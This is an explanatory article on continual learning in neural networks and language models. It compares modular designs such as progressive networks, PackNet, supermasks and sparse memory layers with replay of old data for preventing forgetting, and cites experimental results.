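The GRAM experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help someone carry out a dangerous task. The researchers also did not train a GRAM model to follow instructions, as developers do with nearly every model they release. That training could strengthen or erode the separation, and developers would have to decide which modules to leave on during it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will.

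## Do separate modules prevent forgetting when a network keeps learning?

Separate modules prevent forgetting completely if later training never changes the weights that an old task uses. However, the network then has to grow or eventually run out of free weights, tasks learn less from one another, and the system has to pick the right modules for each input. Language models forget much less when training changes only a few entries in a large memory, though they may also learn less. Mixing old data into the new training is simpler, and in one recent comparison it reduced forgetting far more than the choice of architecture did.

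### One weight, two tasks

Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input. Task A requires an output of 3 for an input of 1, so training sets *w* to 3 and the error on A is 0. Task B then requires −1 for the same input. Training on B moves *w* to −1, which raises the error on A to 4, because training uses only the data for B and doesn't take the error on A into account.

Giving each task its own weight prevents this forgetting. One weight stays at 3 and the other settles at −1. But the network is now twice as large, and because the input is 1 in both tasks, it needs another signal to determine which weight to use.

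Separation also affects how quickly the network learns B. The table compares a shared weight, which is at 3 when training on B begins, with a new weight that starts at 0.

| Output that B requires | Shared weight: error on B at the start | Shared weight: error on A afterwards | New weight: error on B at the start | New weight: error on A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
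| −1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Sharing modules between similar tasks saves a lot of learning and causes little forgetting, but it saves less and causes more forgetting when the tasks are very different. A method that always shares modules or always separates them will therefore do badly on some sequences of tasks.

If the new weight starts as a copy of the old one, B begins only 0.2 away from its target and A stays intact. But copying helps only the later task. If B has far more data, and those data show that 3.2 was the better value for A too, A's frozen weight can't improve.

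### Three designs that freeze old weights

Rusu and colleagues introduced progressive networks in 2016. Training on the first task produces an ordinary network, called a column. When the second task arrives, the training program freezes that column and adds another beside it. Each layer of the new column reads from its own previous layer and from the matching layer of every older column. For layer *i* of column *k*,

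$$h_i^{(k)}=f\Big(W_i^{(k)}h_{i-1}^{(k)}+\sum_{j<k}U_i^{(k:j)}h_{i-1}^{(j)}\Big),$$

where *h* stands for activations, *W* for the new column's own weights, *U* for the weights on the cross-connections and *f* for the nonlinear function. The new column can use features that an older one has learned, or set the cross-connections near zero and ignore them. This gives exact protection together with some transfer, but the network grows quickly. Ten tasks need ten columns and 45 sets of cross-connections between pairs of columns, and 100 tasks need 4,950 sets.

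PackNet, which Mallya and Lazebnik published in 2018, keeps the network the same size and packs the tasks into it:

1. Train the network on the first task.
2. Set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, then briefly retrain the rest to repair the damage.
3. Freeze the surviving weights and record which ones they are.
4. Train only the freed weights on the next task, with the frozen ones still switched on, and repeat.

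An old task may lose a little accuracy when its own weights are pruned, but later tasks can't reduce that accuracy further. However, the network has limited space for new tasks. If every task keeps half of the weights that are still free, the fifth task starts with about 6 per cent of the network available and keeps about 3 per cent.

Supermasks in Superposition (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) leaves the weights at their random starting values and learns a mask for each task that marks which weights to keep. This works because a mask search can succeed even in an untrained network. Two tasks can use the same weight without conflict because it never changes. A mask needs one bit per weight, about a thirty-second of the storage for a network with 32-bit weights. However, the weights hold nothing learned from earlier tasks, so transfer is limited to starting a new mask from the old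 ones.

| Design | Are old tasks protected exactly? | Must someone name the task at test time? | What runs out or grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | Yes | Yes, to choose a column | Columns and cross-connections |
| PackNet | Yes, once pruned and retrained | Yes, to choose a mask | Free weights |
| Supermasks in Superposition | Yes | Not always | Stored masks |

Supermasks can sometimes be used without knowing which task an input belongs to, because the wrong mask usually produces an uncertain prediction. The method mixes all the masks and calculates which one would make the prediction more confident if given more weight. Wortsman and colleagues found that one such calculation was often enough to pick the right mask from 2,500 when the tasks were versions of digit recognition with differently scrambled pixels. Those versions are easy to tell apart, though, and confidence can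 be unreliable when tasks are similar.

### Modules that check whether an input is familiar

Local module composition (LMC) works without being told which task an input belongs to, because every module has a small test of whether its input is familiar. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, built it for image classifiers with several modules in each layer. In most layers, the test is a small network that reconstructs the module's input from its output. This network trains on the same images as the module, so a large error means the input is unfamiliar.

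The layer's output is a weighted sum of its modules' outputs. If module *m* has a rebuilding error of *ℓ<sub>m</sub>*, its share is

$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\ell_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j}}.$$

Two modules with errors of 1 and 3 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. Errors of 10 and 12 would give the same shares, even though neither module suits the input. LMC therefore also records each module's usual error and how much it varies. If a module's error is normally about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, an error of 10 is 18 standard deviations above normal. When this deviation, usually averaged over a batch, exceeds a chosen threshold for every module in a layer, LMC adds a new module.

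A new module could produce outputs unlike the inputs that later layers were trained on, which would make the program add more modules there. To avoid this, the program first trains the new module to produce outputs similar to those inputs, and adds no other modules in the meantime. It freezes modules once their task ends, so someone still has to mark where each task begins during training, though not during testing.

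### Returning tasks and shuffled labels

Ostapenko and colleagues tested LMC on five short sequences of image-classification tasks. In four of them, the last task was a version of the first. They compared LMC with MNTDP, an earlier modular method that searches for a good path through the modules for each task and needs the task's name to find that path again. The table shows average accuracy (%) across all tasks at the end of training. LMC, replay and the second version of MNTDP work without the task's name.

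| How the sequence ends | LMC | MNTDP, task named | MNTDP, task guessed | Replay | A separate network per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task again, with less data | 67.2 | 66.3 | 41.9 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| First task again, with more data | 62.2 | 62.6 | 43.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |
| First task with slightly altered images | 68.5 | 67.9 | 32.7 | 58.8 | 63.1 |
| First task with its labels shuffled | 55.1 | 65.8 | 37.9 | 47.6 | 63.1 |
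| An unrelated task | 63.5 | 64.0 | 35.1 | 58.6 | 63.9 |

Separate networks never forget, but LMC scored about 5 percentage points higher on two of the sequences because it could reuse what it had learned. On unrelated tasks, where there was little to reuse, the two scored about the same. The example with one weight shows the same pattern.

The version of MNTDP that has to guess the task picks the path with the most confident prediction, much as supermasks do. It scored 19 to 35 points lower than the version that was told the task. LMC chooses modules by how familiar their input is, which worked much better. But when a later task used the same kind of images as the first with the labels shuffled, LMC gave the first task's answers, and no method can get this right from the image alone.

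LMC's results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points on the sequence that ended with more data. Giving all the weight to the single most familiar module made LMC worse on every sequence.

Familiarity tests can combine modules in ways that no training task required, which stored paths can't do. Ostapenko and colleagues trained LMC on five pairs of digits, each in a single combination of colours, and then tested it on all 25 pairings of digits and colours. LMC did much better than MNTDP on the unseen pairings, by 24 percentage points in one case, but it failed badly without the stage that fits new modules to the existing ones. The researchers also merged the modules of two separately trained models and used the result without further training. This resembles, in simpler form, building a language model from experts that different owners have trained.

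LMC showed a weakness on longer sequences. In this test, it used the task's name to choose the output layer, but still chose all the other modules by familiarity.

| Sequence | LMC: accuracy (per cent) | LMC: modules | MNTDP: accuracy (per cent) | MNTDP: modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks | 62.4 | 50 | 64.6 | 64 |
| 100 tasks | 63.9 | 32 | 68.9 | 142 |

LMC used far fewer modules, but allowing it more did not close the gap. On the longer sequence, a version with 98 modules reached only about 61 per cent. Ostapenko and colleagues conclude that picking the right modules gets harder as the number of candidates grows. Freezing the old modules doesn't prevent this failure, because it keeps their knowledge in the network but doesn't ensure that the right modules are reliably selected.

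### Which layers should learn the news?

The new text that a language model keeps learning from isn't divided into clear tasks. One approach is to keep the model's design and train only some of its layers. Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell (2024), in *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models*, looked for the layers involved in knowledge that goes out of date. They used examples of facts that change, such as Joe Biden's job in 2020 and 2021, and of new things, such as Hurricane Grace.

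They measured the size of the gradient in each layer when the model predicted words that carried such knowledge, and divided it by the size for ordinary text. In two versions of GPT-2, with 110 million and 770 million weights, the ratio was between 4 and 15. It was largest in the early and middle layers, and larger in attention than in the MLP blocks. Causal tracing had suggested that GPT-2 recalls facts in its MLP blocks. The two findings need not conflict, because a large gradient shows where a small change to the weights would affect the prediction most, which may not be where the fact is stored.

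Fernandez and colleagues used the ratios either to freeze every layer whose ratio is below average or to scale each layer's learning rate in proportion to its ratio. With scaling, layers with ratios of 4, 8 and 12 learn at one third, two thirds and all of the normal rate. Both methods need a sample of time-sensitive facts to calculate the ratios.

The table shows the smaller model's perplexity after it trained on a year of edits to Wikipedia. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. A rise on familiar subjects indicates forgetting.

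| Training on the edits | Familiar subjects | New subjects | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 62.6 | 80.5 |
| All layers | 64.1 | 72.4 | 83.4 |
| Selected layers | 57.8 | 65.1 | 74.6 |
| All layers, with replay | 54.1 | 61.5 | 82.2 |
| Selected layers, with replay | 53.5 | 61.5 | 76.4 |
| LoRA | 55.8 | 65.6 | 80.1 |
| LoRA, selected layers | 58.1 | 67.6 | 78.8 |

Ordinary training made the model worse at everything, including the new subjects it was trained on. Freezing some layers undid 72 per cent of the forgetting and improved predictions of changed facts, but combining it with LoRA increased forgetting. In the larger model, freezing layers undid only 17 per cent of the forgetting caused by ordinary training, so the benefit may shrink as models grow. Whole layers are also crude units to freeze, since each one handles both old and new knowledge.

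### A few hundred slots out of a million

Memory layers offer much smaller units. A memory layer is a very large lookup table in which each slot holds a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's activations with the keys, picks the slots that match best and returns a weighted average of their values. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are trained weights and don't come from earlier tokens. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million slots replaces one of the 22 MLP blocks. Each of the table's four heads reads 32 slots per token.

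Training every slot that new text uses still causes a lot of forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore train only the slots that are unusually active on the new text. They score each slot *i* with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

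Here *c*(*i*) is the number of times the new batch reads the slot, |*B*| is the number of background batches of general text, and *b*(*i*) is how many of those background batches use the slot. Suppose there are 1,000 background batches. A slot that accounts for 5 per cent of the reads in the new batch but is used by 999 background batches scores 0.00005. A slot that accounts for 1 per cent of the reads but is used by only nine background batches scores 0.046, about 900 times as much. The program trains the slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else for that step.

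In their main test, they taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, using several paraphrases of each and training 500 slots at a time. They then measured how far its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89 |
| LoRA | 71 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11 |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. In a second test, the model was trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages. All three methods did equally well on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again forgot much less.

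The three methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes. Lin and colleagues chose the best optimiser for each method, and report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used the same one. With the sparse method's optimiser, LoRA and full fine-tuning forgot less than with their own, but also learned less. NaturalQuestions was also a hard test. Versions of the ordinary model that had barely changed scored only about 0.14 out of 1, so the large percentage losses are small in absolute terms.

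No slot is reserved for a single fact. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by every paraphrase of a fact and the matching question, and typically found between 100 and 500. The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169, but training as few as 25 slots at a time was enough for the model to answer correctly. The method therefore makes forgetting less likely, whereas PackNet rules it out. Protection also depends on the background text. When Lin and colleagues used the trivia questions themselves as the background, the model forgot more, because the scores no longer identified the slots that general text relies on. The method's advantage is that it doesn't need task names or boundaries between tasks.

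### Less forgetting, but also less learning

Lin and colleagues' model had a memory from the start of training, but most existing models don't have one. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added three memory layers to an already trained model with half a billion weights, trained them first on general conversations and then taught the model to answer medical exam questions. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

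| Method | Medical exam (per cent correct) | General trivia (per cent correct) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Memory alongside the MLP blocks | 36.9 | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Memory in place of the MLP blocks | 35.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 | 18.9 |

Memory alongside the MLP blocks almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned only about half as much as with LoRA. The memory figures in the table come from a new rule for choosing slots. With Lin and colleagues' rule, this version improved on the exam by just 0.2 points. Gupta and colleagues tested each method at a single setting, so LoRA might also have forgotten little if stopped after the same small gain. Lin and colleagues did vary the settings, and their method kept its advantage.

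The same four researchers had reported a similar experiment a month earlier in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). They replaced MLP blocks with memory and found less forgetting than with full fine-tuning. The better rule for choosing memory slots depended on the dataset. However, the paper gives two different accounts of which data the model was trained on, and the researchers later found that replacing MLP blocks seriously damages the model.

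Other recent work uses models with a built-in table for n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. *Delta N-gram* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by the same authors on a 48-layer mixture of experts. Writing new knowledge only into the table shifted the model's internal representations of general mathematics text by 26 per cent, compared with 64 to 97 per cent for LoRA, and the shift did not grow as more tasks arrived. Such a shift is only an indirect sign of forgetting, since representations can change without changing the model's answers. *Delta N-gram*'s own method leaves the original table untouched and stores all changes in a separate patch, so an operator could undo them by removing the patch. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores a separate update for each edited n-gram, which the model adds only when that exact sequence of tokens appears. Text without the sequence is completely unaffected,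 but a paraphrase that avoids the sequence would presumably miss the update.

Memory layers also work at a larger scale. *Memory layers at scale*, by Berges and Oguz, reports training them with up to 128 billion weights in the memory and comparing them with base models of up to 8 billion. The paper tested how well the models perform after ordinary training, not how much they forget, so Lin and colleagues' results at 1.3 billion weights still need confirming in larger models.

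### When one network does just as well

All these methods assume that keeping weights separate is worth some effort. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, tested when that is true, using small recurrent networks and a task other researchers had designed for people. In task A, the network learns where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter. A single rule links the seasons. For example, every plant's winter position might be 90 degrees on from its summer position. Task B uses six new plants with the same rule, a slightly different rule or a very different one. The network learns A, then B, then returns to A.

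Korte and colleagues compared a single network of 50 recurrent units with a modular network that had two groups of 25 and a shared output layer. The modular network sent the plants from task A to one group and those from task B to the other. They multiplied each network's starting weights by one of five factors, from 0.001 to 2. Large starting weights lead to activations that vary in many independent directions, while small ones lead to activations that vary in only a few. They trained about 3,050 networks in total.

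When activations varied in many directions, the single network retained task A about as well as the modular one did. When they varied in only a few, the single network often applied B's rule to questions about A, especially if the rules were very different, while the modular network stayed accurate. Korte and colleagues explain this by saying that two tasks compete for space only when there are few directions to use. This is geometrically plausible, because two random directions in a plane have an average cosine similarity of 0.64, ignoring the sign, so a change along one has a large effect along the other, while in 50 dimensions the average is 0.11.

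The modular network's success is not very surprising, because the group for A received no input while the network learned B, and the group's units had no offsets that could activate them without it. Training on B should therefore have changed nothing in that group or in its connections to the output, so the tasks should have shared only the output layer's offsets. The single network's results are more informative, because they show that forgetting can be slight without any protection.

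Several checks support the main finding. The single network had 1,250 more recurrent weights, so a shortage of weights can't explain why it forgot more. The pattern also held for wider and deeper networks, and when half of the possible connections between the two groups were present. But the advantage of modules shrank when both groups received every input, so some of it came from information about which task was which. Changing the size of the starting weights also alters how training proceeds, and Korte and colleagues accept that they did not isolate the number of dimensions as the cause.

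These results are evidence against the claim that separation always helps. They don't establish which case a large language model resembles. Its layers have thousands of dimensions but may hold far more features than that through superposition, and ordinary fine-tuning causes forgetting.

### Replaying old data

Forgetting often happens even though one set of weights would suit both tasks. Suppose a network has two weights that start at 0, and its output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), and training raises both weights to 1. Task B requires 0 for the input (1, 0), so training lowers *w*<sub>1</sub> to 0, and the output on A falls to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would suit both tasks. Alternating between A and B leads to these weights, because each return to A moves *w*<sub>2</sub> closer to 2 and each return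 to B lowers *w*<sub>1</sub> to 0 again.

Replay mixes some old data into the new. It needs no modules, so there is no need to choose between them at test time. When the tasks truly conflict, replay can only compromise. In the example with one weight, drawing a quarter of the training examples from task A would leave *w* at 0, with an error of 3 on A and 1 on B.

In *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) directly compared replay and architecture in language models. They tested a dense model, a mixture of experts and a new design called NESTOR, which sends each token to a few of several parallel groups of layers, each with its own attention and experts. They chose versions with similar losses, although the dense one had about a billion weights and the other two used about 500 million at a time. They then trained each model separately on books,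 mathematics, code and German, and measured how much its loss rose on the kind of text it was first trained on.

Without replay, the mixture of experts forgot about 17 per cent less than the dense model, and NESTOR forgot 3 per cent less than the mixture. Replay, which took a quarter of the training tokens from the original data, reduced forgetting by about 70 per cent in all three models, and they still made about 94 per cent of the gains on the new subjects that they had made without it. The comparison suggests that dividing a model into experts gives only modest protection by itself. It does not test strict separation, because no expert was reserved for a subject and training could change all of them.

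Replaying even a little old data may reduce forgetting considerably. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when old data made up only 10 per cent of the training mixture. With the same amount of replay, it forgot less when the old data covered a wider range of facts. Replay doesn't eliminate forgetting, though. In the *FOREVER* (2026) experiments, replaying old examples at fixed intervals still left scores on earlier tasks 9 to 15 points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. Timing the replay by how fast the model was changing gave an average score of 61.5 per cent, compared with 58.7 for the best competing method.

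Replay keeps all the weights trainable, so new data can also improve performance on old tasks. In Ostapenko and colleagues' sequence where the first task returned with more data, the replay network averaged 6 points higher across its tasks at the end than just after learning each one. It also beat LMC and the separate networks on that sequence, but it did worse than both on the other four.

Lin and colleagues object that replay becomes less efficient as a model gains experience, because there is more to rehearse. Replay is also awkward for models trained in several stages, each with its own data. When the old data are private or no longer available, protecting the weights may be the only option. But neither Lin and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues compared sparse memory with replay, so their results don't show which would forget less for the same amount of computing.

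The two remedies can also be combined. In Fernandez and colleagues' smaller model, replay preserved familiar knowledge better than training only selected layers did, but was worse at updating changed facts. Using both gave the lowest perplexity on familiar subjects after the first year of edits and kept most of the improvement on changed facts. After the second year, however, the combination did slightly worse on familiar subjects than replay alone, with a perplexity of 52.8 compared with 52.0.
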